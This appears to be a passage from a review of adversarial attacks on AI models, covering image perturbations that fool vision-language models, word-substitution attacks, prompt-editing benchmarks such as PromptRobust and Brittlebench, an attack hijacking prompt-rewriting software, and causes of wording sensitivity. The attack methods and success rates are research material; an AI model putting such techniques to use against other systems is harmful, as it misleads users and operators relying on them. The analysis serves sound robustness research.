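The image measure tested by Laidlaw and colleagues had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Comparable measures for text had almost no correlation with readers' suspicion in the study by Tonni and colleagues. Some of this contrast comes from the studies' methods. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages over whole attacks, which smooths out disagreement between people, while Tonni and colleagues correlated scores for individual texts. Even so, software seems much better at predicting what people will notice in a picture than what they will find odd in a sentence.

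None of these studies matches the text studies exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues let people compare the altered picture with the original, whereas a reader judging whether a text is suspicious sees only the edited version. People looking for perturbed pictures also know what a clean photograph looks like, but people judging a review have to decide whether a computer altered it or its author wrote badly. There is also no common scale for comparing a change of 8/255 to every pixel with a change of, say, three words in twenty.

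An image attack also usually remains valid when people can see the perturbation, because someone who notices faint speckling on a picture of a dog still sees a dog. In a text, the odd word that reveals the edit may itself change the meaning and make the attack invalid.

### Detecting and removing perturbations with software

Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors showed that software has not dependably detected image perturbations. General-purpose models aren't dependable detectors either. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes detected strange artefacts in a perturbed picture and zoomed in on them, but its final description still tended to match the attacker's target. The attack succeeded on 98% of the pictures given to o3.

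Perturbations can also fool detectors of AI-generated images. In an example from Eddoubi and colleagues, a commercial detector rated a fake news picture as fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers added a perturbation built on another detector, the commercial detector rated the picture as real with 91% confidence.

A system can also try to clean every picture without deciding which ones are perturbed. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and a method called DiffPure adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it. These are the success rates of M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, as percentages, against three older models:

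| Model | No cleaning | JPEG | Light DiffPure | Heavy DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 72 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67 | 68 | 20 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97 | 82 | 56 | 8 |

Cleaning could also be used to detect attacks, by comparing the model's answers about a picture before and after cleaning and flagging the picture if they differ. With GPT-4o, heavy cleaning would expose most of the successful attacks and JPEG compression almost none. But heavy cleaning comes close to redrawing the picture, and Zhao and colleagues give no results for pictures that hadn't been attacked, so the false-alarm rate could be high. The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the cleaning, and one who did could plan for it.

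Hummel and colleagues tried a simpler kind of cleaning on their handwritten digits, rounding each value to one of 16 levels. Accuracy under the twenty-step attack rose from 32.47% to 46.56%, still less than half the original accuracy.

### Attacking pictures and captions in the same model

Comparing an attack on an image classifier with one on a text classifier can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the model, because both differ. Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They wrote "netw0rk" for "network", added stray spaces and appended "Thanks for your time." None of the spam messages they show switched from spam to legitimate. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text.

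The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The image attack used gradients to search for the worst change, while the text edits were fixed in advance. A fair counterpart to those edits would have been random noise on the digits, which networks usually tolerate well. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that the text experiment used no search and only a few hand-picked edits. In one case their edits even helped the filter, which had missed a spam message until the character swaps made it look suspicious.

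Models that match pictures with captions allow a closer comparison, because an attacker can change either the picture or the caption and leave the other alone. Liu and colleagues report results for four such models: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer for images and one with an older convolutional network. The task is to find the right caption for a picture among 5,000 captions. The image attack takes ten gradient steps with an epsilon of 2/255, and the text attack uses BERT-Attack to replace one word in each caption. These are the attack success rates, as percentages:

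| Model tested | Picture changed, aimed at this model | Picture changed, aimed at another | Caption changed, aimed at this model | Caption changed, aimed at another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 52.5 | 2.1 to 6.2 | 11.6 | 8.9 to 11.9 |
| TCL | 77.9 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 14.5 | 11.8 to 12.6 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 70.9 | 1.1 to 9.0 | 28.3 | 27.1 to 29.7 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 86.5 | 5.4 to 10.3 | 30.4 | 30.4 to 33.5 |

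Image perturbations work much better than caption edits against the model that supplied the gradients, but caption edits work better against every other model. Caption edits succeed about equally often whichever model the attacker targeted, so unlike image perturbations, they hardly exploit any weakness specific to one model.

One possible explanation is that the four models share a weakness with certain words. Another is that many of the swaps changed what the caption described, in which case any competent model should stop matching it to the picture. Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues often gave BERT-Attack's texts the wrong label, so invalid captions probably account for some of these successes. Liu and colleagues used no human readers, so the proportion is unknown.

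The comparison also depends on the perturbation budgets, and nobody has shown that changing one word in a caption is equivalent to a perturbation of 2/255 in an image. The image attack was basic, too. Zhao and colleagues' results show that image perturbations can transfer very well when the attacker uses a larger epsilon (16/255) and several models.

Liu and colleagues' method, HQA-VLAttack, changes both the picture and the caption. With a perturbation built on ALBEF, it succeeded against TCL 73.0% of the time, compared with 17.6% for simply combining the two separate attacks. Both approaches had the same limits on the number of words changed and the size of the pixel changes, so most of the gain comes from better planning. But HQA-VLAttack relaxes the check on meaning. It takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and accepts any word with a cosine similarity above 0.4, far below the 0.9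 that Morris and colleagues derived from people's ratings. Liu and colleagues say these vectors guarantee consistent meaning, but a threshold of 0.4 cannot guarantee that.

The main figures for each kind of attack are below. Those for text come from TextFooler, except for visibility, which covers several attacks.

| Attack | Access to the target | Cost per input | Visibility | Transfer to other models |
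|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, gradient steps | weights and gradients | about 3 forward passes for one step, 60 for twenty | people mostly miss 1/255; estimates for 8/255 run from 27% to over 80% flagged | 1% to 10% success at 2/255 with a basic attack |
| Image, guided by outputs | scores or labels | one query per trial change, with very many trials if the attacker tests each value separately | depends on epsilon and the pattern of the change | the search runs on the target itself |
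| Image, built on other models | none during the search | 24 seconds or more on a graphics card, then one query | 27% flagged at 8/255, 42% at 16/255 | 60% success on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 16/255 |
| Text, word by word | scores | 166 queries for 20 words, 4,403 for 885, plus human checking | 27% to 60% flagged, compared with 17% to 21% of originals | other networks mislabelled about 15% of edited IMDB reviews and 42% to 45% of edited SNLI pairs |

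## Testing the instructions given to a language model

A word attack can take hundreds of queries to make a model misjudge one review. Editing a prompt can cause many errors at once, because developers usually write one instruction and put it in front of every input. Suppose a company uses a single prompt to sort 100,000 customer messages, and the model gets 90% of them right. An edit to the prompt that lowers accuracy to 80% causes 10,000 more errors, while an edit to one message can cause at most one.

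A universal trigger can affect as many inputs as a prompt, but someone has to add it, and it often looks odd. A prompt is already there. The person who writes it normally wants right answers, and outsiders rarely get to change it. The practical worry is therefore that an innocent choice of words lowers accuracy without anyone noticing. It can also distort a benchmark that tests a model with only one wording.

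### PromptRobust

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, first released as PromptBench, adapted existing attacks on input texts so that they edit the prompt instead. If $P$ is the prompt, $\delta$ the edit, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of permitted edits and $D$ a dataset of inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f([P + \delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

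where $f$ is the target model, $L$ measures how wrong its answer is, and the square brackets mean that the prompt comes before the input. An ordinary attack has one $x$ and no sum. The sum makes the search expensive, because the only way to judge a candidate prompt is to run it on the whole dataset. Making one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the data. For a set of 872 film-review sentences, that is about 87,000 queries, over 500 times as many as TextFooler needed for a short review.

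The benchmark has seven attacks at four levels. These are examples of what they did to a prompt that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer":

| Level | Attack | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructorr" for "instructor" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "answex" for "answer" |
| Word | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
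| Word | BERT-Attack | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" |
| Meaning | Translation | the whole prompt becomes "Compute the result of" |

For the translation attack, GPT-4 wrote prompts in six languages and Google's translator turned them into English. The resulting prompt is the only one in the table that reads like a normal instruction. "Calculate the address" is nonsense, and "calculate the sum" could lead the model to add when the problem calls for something else. CheckList counts as a sentence-level attack, although it appends ten random letters and digits rather than a sentence.

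Zhu and colleagues tested eight kinds of task with 13 datasets, from sentiment and inference to translation and mathematics. Some prompts described the task, and others gave the model a role, such as a sentiment classifier. Both came with and without three solved examples, making four types of prompt. The researchers wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that worked best. With three prompts of each type, 13 datasets, seven attacks and five target models, there were 5,460 adversarial prompts. The published total is 4,788 because it leaves out 672 cases on datasets where two of the models gave meaningless output.

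### The performance drop rate

Some models start with much higher scores than others, so Zhu and colleagues report relative losses. The performance drop rate is

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the edited prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, the rate is 1 − 63/90 = 0.30. A fall from 20% to 14% gives the same rate, although accuracy drops by only 6 points instead of 27. The rate is negative if the edit raises accuracy.

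The averages by attack were 0.33 for BERT-Attack, 0.31 for TextFooler, 0.22 for translation, 0.21 and 0.17 for the two misspelling attacks, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the added strings. The models differed much more:

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Random string | All seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
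| Flan-T5-large | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The average drop was 0.21 for prompts that included solved examples and 0.33 or 0.34 for prompts that did not, probably because a model can work out the task from the examples even if the instruction is damaged.

### Problems with the PromptRobust results

Vicuna's drop rate of 0.69 is weak evidence of extreme fragility, because the model could hardly do the tasks even with unedited prompts. Its accuracy with those prompts averaged 21% on a sentiment task with two labels, where guessing would get about half, though the three prompts chosen for attack probably did better than that average. When accuracy starts this low, a few changed answers produce a huge drop rate in either direction. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna prompts that BERT-Attack had edited to mislead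 Flan-T5, the average drop rate was −1.39, so accuracy more than doubled on average.

GPT-4's 0.08 is hard to compare with the others because Zhu and colleagues did not search for prompts that would mislead GPT-4. That search would have cost too much, so they reused the prompts made against ChatGPT. They acknowledge that GPT-4's apparent robustness may only mean that those prompts transfer poorly. Their transfer test allows a fairer comparison. ChatGPT's most damaging BERT-Attack prompts lowered the scores of Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 by only 0.05 and 0.08, whereas BERT-Attack prompts also made against ChatGPT lowered GPT-4's score by 0.27. So GPT-4 may have been more fragile than the two smaller models, or it may have shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses.

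The overall figure for word attacks is also uncertain. *PromptRobust* gives the average drop as 39% in its introduction and 33% in its discussion of results, while its results table lists averages of 0.31 and 0.33. The plain means of the 13 datasets in that table are slightly higher, at 0.34 and 0.35.

To check validity, five people compared 100 edited prompts with the originals and judged at least 85% acceptable on average. They seem to have been lenient, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with". The similarity threshold for TextFooler's replacement words was also only 0.6, compared with Morris and colleagues' 0.9. Excluding the rejected prompts lowers the mean drops for the two word attacks to about 0.29 and 0.30, so most of the measured drop remains.

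Zhu and colleagues say they want to imitate the mistakes of honest users, not to attack anyone. But their search keeps an edit because it lowers the model's performance, and honest users don't choose their typing mistakes that way. A drop of 0.33 is therefore closer to the worst case than to the effect of an ordinary synonym.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues combined edited prompts with the edited inputs of *Adversarial GLUE*. GPT-4's average accuracy over five tasks was 81% on ordinary texts and 67% on the edited inputs with ordinary prompts. When TextFooler edited the prompts as well, average accuracy fell to 11%. On the sentiment task, accuracy was 2% with TextFooler's prompts and zero with BERT-Attack's.

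A model that could no longer tell positive film reviews from negative ones would still get about half of them right. GPT-4's accuracy of zero suggests that it was answering in a form the scoring program did not recognise, or had stopped doing the task. Zhu and colleagues give an example from another attack, in which a model asked to choose between "positive" and "negative" replied "None of the above choices". This is a failure for anyone whose software expects one of those two words, but it isn't evidence that the model misread the review.

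*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring responses with simple rules that look for an expected string or pattern. Accuracy varied much less between prompts when a language model read each response and judged whether it was right. Carefully designed rules also gave stable results. On one new benchmark, the models ranked similarly under twelve different prompt templates, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

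This is a good reason to read a sample of the answers marked wrong before reporting a drop. But better scoring can't remove every effect of wording, because sometimes the model does choose a different answer.

### Formats and paraphrases

Later researchers often stopped searching for harmful edits and instead tried many reasonable versions of a prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and the marks that separate parts of a prompt. One version might put "Answer:" before the answer and another "ANSWER -". *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, though the typical gap is surely much smaller. The format has no bearing on the right answer, so any consistent gap is a fault in the model or the scoring. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*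 (2026) repeats the 2024 study's advice to report how results vary across plausible formats, because results from a single format can mislead.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested language models with paraphrased instructions. Sadrieh describes their test as covering 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million instances. Different paraphrases changed the models' scores and ranking, so a company could pick the wrong model because of how a benchmark's designers worded the instruction.

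Larger models did not necessarily perform more consistently when instructions were reworded. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its standard deviation across wordings was slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133.

In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, which complicates the idea of a good or bad prompt. The same wording helped on some questions and hurt on others. On average, this pairing of phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. It accounted for over 70% on two tasks, ANLI (a set of inference problems) and WiC (which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences).

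An edited prompt is used with every input, but it doesn't make the model's answer worse on all of them. A model can score 80% with each of two prompts and still give different answers to up to 40% of the questions, if it answers none of them wrongly with both prompts.

### Attacks on software that rewrites prompts

Some systems rewrite a user's request before answering it, to try to get a better response. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this step. The attacker makes small changes to the request so that the rewriting software selects a version that departs from what the user meant.

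The attack splits a text into clauses and hides the verbs and plural nouns. BERT ranks possible replacements for each hidden word. After each clause, the attack compares the edited text so far with the original, so that one bad choice early on does not ruin the whole text. If the two differ too much, it moves 50 places up BERT's list to a safer word, and if they are too similar, it moves 50 places down.

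One example asks how much bubble bath Isabelle needs at a hotel with 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms, at 10 ml per guest. In the edited version, she "is employed" at the hotel instead of working there, she "prepares" the baths instead of running them, and the single rooms become "single accommodations". The answer is still 400 ml and the text reads well enough, so the edit is plausible by the standards of most word attacks.

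On GSM8K, the attack succeeded 68% of the time against GPT-4o and 91% of the time against GPT-4. On two sets of ordinary questions, it succeeded against GPT-4o only 20% and 21% of the time.

The experiments as described send the edited questions straight to the models, so the results don't show that rewriting software is vulnerable. The results are also weak evidence about mathematics, because the models had to give a number without any working, and GPT-4o got only 47.5% of the unedited problems right. A model that has to guess at a calculation may change its answer for almost any reason.

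Zhang and colleagues report using 1,000 questions from each dataset, but every GSM8K accuracy in their main table is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions. If so, the 91% success rate against GPT-4 would mean that the model solved 11 of the original problems and one of the edited ones. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B also varies between tables, from 57% in the main comparison to 90% in a later test with the same number of candidate words.

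### Brittlebench

A much larger test appeared in October 2026. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 15 preset variations to existing benchmarks, mainly six sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the variations into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typing mistakes or extra spaces, drop common words such as "the", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the text.
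- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything the paraphrasing model likes.

"Prompt" here means everything sent to the model. The word-level changes and paraphrases alter the questions, so these results are more about the wording of inputs than of a shared instruction.

Romanou and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons for a model's mixed results: some questions are hard for it however they are worded, and others it gets right or wrong depending on the wording. An invented example with four questions in four versions shows how the calculation works:

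| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Half of the 16 answers are right, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If $Y$ is the result, $D$ the question and $P$ the version, this variance splits into two parts:

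$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

The difficulty part is the variance of the values in the last column, which have a mean of 0.5. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The wording part is the average of the variances within each row. The values for questions 1 and 4 never change, so their variance is 0, while questions 2 and 3 each have a variance of 0.25. The average is 0.125. The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the sum of the two parts, which is 0.5 here.

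The last two versions in the table both score 50%, but the model gets different questions right with each. The brittleness score reflects such changes, which don't show up in a comparison of averages.

In the real tests, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and for more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A large share doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes many errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four versions each. It always gets 96 right and fails each of the other four in just one version. Its accuracy is 99%, yet its brittleness score is 0.76, because there are no consistently hard questions to explain the few errors. Similarly, wording explained over half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which Romanou and colleagues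 attribute to models having reached similar levels of skill.

They also ran each version only once, so their calculation counts any variation in a model's answers to identical text as an effect of wording. They therefore describe the part attributed to wording as an upper bound.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

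| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude's 6.5 points in the word-level column come from runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text. GPT-5's 9.3 come from typing mistakes, and the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of getting one, a rate few people reach when typing. Nothing in the column involves synonyms. The abstract's figure of about 21% matches what Llama 3.1 8B lost when five quotation marks surrounded the question, which is also far from fluent text.

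The paraphrases, the fluent part of the test, had little effect on most models. People rated about 98% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality. GPT-4o wrote them all, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, paraphrases written by people could hurt performance more.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the three kinds of paraphrase. The 95% interval for the largest loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, and about 4 when the text gave it a persona. It may have been sensitive to changes in general, not especially to paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many testers do to save money, so the figures don't show its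 best performance.

None of these numbers is a worst case. Brittlebench applies the same list of changes to every model and doesn't search for the wording that would mislead a particular one. Claude's loss of 0.4 points is an average over all the questions for the worst of three kinds of paraphrase. A search like Sharma and colleagues' could try hundreds of paraphrases of each question and keep the one that misled the model.

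### Changed rankings and broken code

A single variation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. (Claude and GPT-5 were not part of this comparison.) That sounds alarming, but it takes very little to change a ranking when two models have similar scores. Romanou and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far the order changed. If $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of models, then

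$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The average rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, and two separate swaps give 0.89, so fluent rewording had about the same effect as two or three such swaps. Adding line breaks around the text lowered the average correlation to 0.63.

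One of the swaps appears in the averages. Llama 3.3 70B beats the older Llama 3.1 70B by 66.4% to 64.7% on the original questions but loses by 65.8% to 66.8% on freely paraphrased ones. A gap this small is a poor basis for choosing between two models if another wording could reverse it.

Among the tasks that require longer answers, HumanEval asks a model to write short programs. Qwen 3 32B's score on it fell from 37.2% to 0.9% after word-level changes because the model copied the faulty spacing into its code. It wrote "numbe r" where it needed "number", so the programs didn't run even when the logic was right. On GSM8K, another of these tasks, adding context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. An original prompt isn't necessarily a good one, so the size of a measured drop depends partly on how well the original suited the model.

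### Medical questions

A language model should give the same diagnosis whether a question says "shortness of breath" or "dyspnoea". *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection. The models were old for 2026 and included GPT-3.5 and two medical models related to BERT. Software replaced medical terms with synonyms or rearranged the sentences, and each condition used 100 questions.

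In one case, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After synonym replacement, it still gave the right diagnosis but ignored an instruction about how to label the parts of its answer, so a program reading the output would have failed to find the diagnosis. After the sentence structure changed, the model incorrectly answered "pulmonary edema".

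The overall figures are less informative than this example. Alkaeed concludes that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, but the matching figures in the results table are the share of valid responses, and a response can be valid in form and still name the wrong disease. Some of the edits may also be invalid. The paper gives "stethoscope", the instrument doctors use to listen to the sounds of the body, as a synonym for "auscultation", which is the act of listening to them.

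Earlier medical studies found effects of very different sizes. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which performance varied by 8% to 50% with phrasing and by 5% to 18% with the order of information. Alkaeed cites a fall of only about 2.8% for GPT-4 when the answer options were reordered. Alkaeed also summarises a study in which distracting sentences lowered the performance of Llama 2 7B by 20% and that of a Mistral model by 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. The tasks and measures differ too much to average these numbers. A hospital would learn more by rewording its own cases and having doctors check that each version still calls for the same diagnosis.

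### Models newer than GPT-5

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025 and have several successors. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) examines how wording affects results on instructions that a program can check. It warns against comparing models on these results without stating the constraint, language, model and checking program used.

*AlienBench* (2026) includes newer models, but it scores the novelty of what they invent about an alien planet, so there is no right answer. It compares its usual prompt with five alternatives written by hand, using ten responses from each model to each version. Across the six wordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.1 to 5.1. Claude scored higher than GPT-6 Astra with four wordings and lower with the other two. With only ten responses per wording, some of these differences are probably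 due to chance.

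## Finding out why a harmless-looking edit changes the answer

When a valid edit changes a model's answer, the tester knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. The model may rely on a misleading cue from its training data, handle a rare word badly, or have been close to a different answer before the edit. Faghih and colleagues only conjecture about why ordinary paraphrases change answers, suggesting for example that different wordings might activate different learned associations. Other researchers have tested particular causes directly.

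The first step is to confirm that the answer really flipped. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the causes of flips in MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. It counts a flip only if a program can read a clear "yes" in one answer and a clear "no" in the other, with no hedging. Running the unedited text several times also helps, because the answer may vary even without an edit.

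### Sentence structure as a cue

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a body of text, such as the one in "Where is Paris located?" If most training questions with that template ask for a country, a model could learn to name a country whenever the template appears, whatever the words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers "France" to that question and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

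The test compares five versions of a prompt. The exact version uses the wording from training. The synonym version ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?") keeps the structure and the meaning. The antonym version ("Where is Paris undefined?") and the disfluent version, made of random words, keep the structure but not the meaning. The paraphrase ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?") keeps the meaning but changes the structure.

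To see whether models can learn such a cue, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences that link pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a country or a musical genre, had its own template. They kept the wording neutral so that no single word revealed the kind of fact. They then tested each pair in its familiar template and in a template from another domain, meaning another kind of fact. These are the scores of the largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters:

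| Version | Example of the wording between the two names | Familiar domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
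| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" (before both names) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The one-billion-parameter model dropped from 0.93 to 0.42 on the exact wording, and the seven-billion-parameter model dropped similarly, from 0.92 to 0.51, so the larger size did not prevent the drop.

Shaib and colleagues conclude that structure can override meaning, because antonyms scored almost as well as synonyms. But this antonym sentence hardly reverses the meaning, since lacking a detachment is much the same as having a connection. It also keeps the short words "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the disfluent sentence keeps only "to". The score fell to 0.13 when random words filled the same structure, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not a typical case. The model seems to have relied on both structure and familiar words.

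The drop across domains is also less surprising than it looks. For one test prompt, "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", the expected answer is "London", but the model answered "England". No reader could tell from the sentence that London was wanted, because only the template indicated which kind of fact to give. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a cue when the training data contain no other, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training data lack other cues.

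### Looking for the same cue in existing models

Shaib and colleagues also describe the pattern of scores that each cause should produce, which is useful even where their own results are mixed:

| What the model relies on | Synonyms in the familiar template | Broken meaning, same structure | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning | high | low | high |
| A memorised pair, such as Paris and France | high | high | high |
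| A memorised prompt | low | low | low |
| Words linked to the domain | high | low | low |
| Structure linked to the domain | high | high | low |

They looked for these patterns in existing models, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-training data. For each input, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as belonging to another domain if it did not. When GPT-4o labelled the sentiment of tweets, its score with synonyms was 0.69 for familiar templates and 0.36 for the others. On an inference task, the scores were 0.44 and 0.21.

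This method would find a gap whatever the cause, because a few synonym swaps probably won't change whether a template works for an input. The gap with random words is more informative, and it was weaker. GPT-4o scored 0.50 in both groups on tweets, and 0.89 and 0.74 on inference. Llama 4 Maverick's inference scores barely differed between the groups, at 0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms and 0.60 and 0.56 with random words. Shaib and colleagues attribute this to memorised pairs.

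The samples may also have been very small, since all of Llama's scores on tweets are consistent with groups of six and nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they could not confirm that FlanV2 was in either model's training data. They also report that sentence structure can affect whether a model declines a request.

In an example that is easier to interpret, they asked GPT-4o-mini "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, and it answered "positive". It answered the usual question and missed the word "not".

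### Cue words and formats from training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace misleading cues back to the training data that produced them. They studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its training data. The model sometimes answered ordinary language questions with computer code if the question used formal words such as "elucidate". That word appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding problems.

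One way to find links between prompt features and a bad response is to retrieve the 1,000 training responses that most resemble it in the relevant way, then count the features of the prompts that led to them. When the bad response was unwanted code, formal and elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times.

Formatting can also be a cue. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the problems contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Many of that dataset's solutions call a Python tool that the finished model can't use. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems, the model wrote code for the missing tool 50% more often. It made up the tool's output, which was often wrong, and its accuracy fell.

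They also gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". The model's answers became 70% shorter, often a single word with no working, and accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed, so the new layout had not simply made the questions harder.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence about the cause. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the response corrects a false premise in a question such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" When a question about Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod took the same form, the model wrongly answered that he hadn't invented it. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions in which the premise was true. Both changes reduced these errors.

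### Rare words and changed tokens

Replacing rare words with common synonyms often restores the original answer, but rarity alone can't explain why an attack has to search for synonyms that work, since randomly chosen synonyms tend to be even rarer than the ones the attack finds. A rare word may also differ slightly in meaning from the word it replaced, and the tokenizer may split it into more pieces.

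Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. It might split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness", which obscures the word's natural parts. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives an inference problem in which replacing "bury" with "hide" corrects the model's answer, and it attributes such errors to words broken up by the tokeniser. But the replacement changes the word as well as its tokens, so the example can't show which change corrected the answer.

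*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of the text by changing only the tokens. For example, the model may receive "probable" as one token or as "prob" and "able". The text is identical, so any change in the answer must come from the split. They found that different splits led OLMo-2 7B to different outputs, some of which solved problems that the model failed to solve with the usual split. During training, the effect of changing the split on the model's internal state shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

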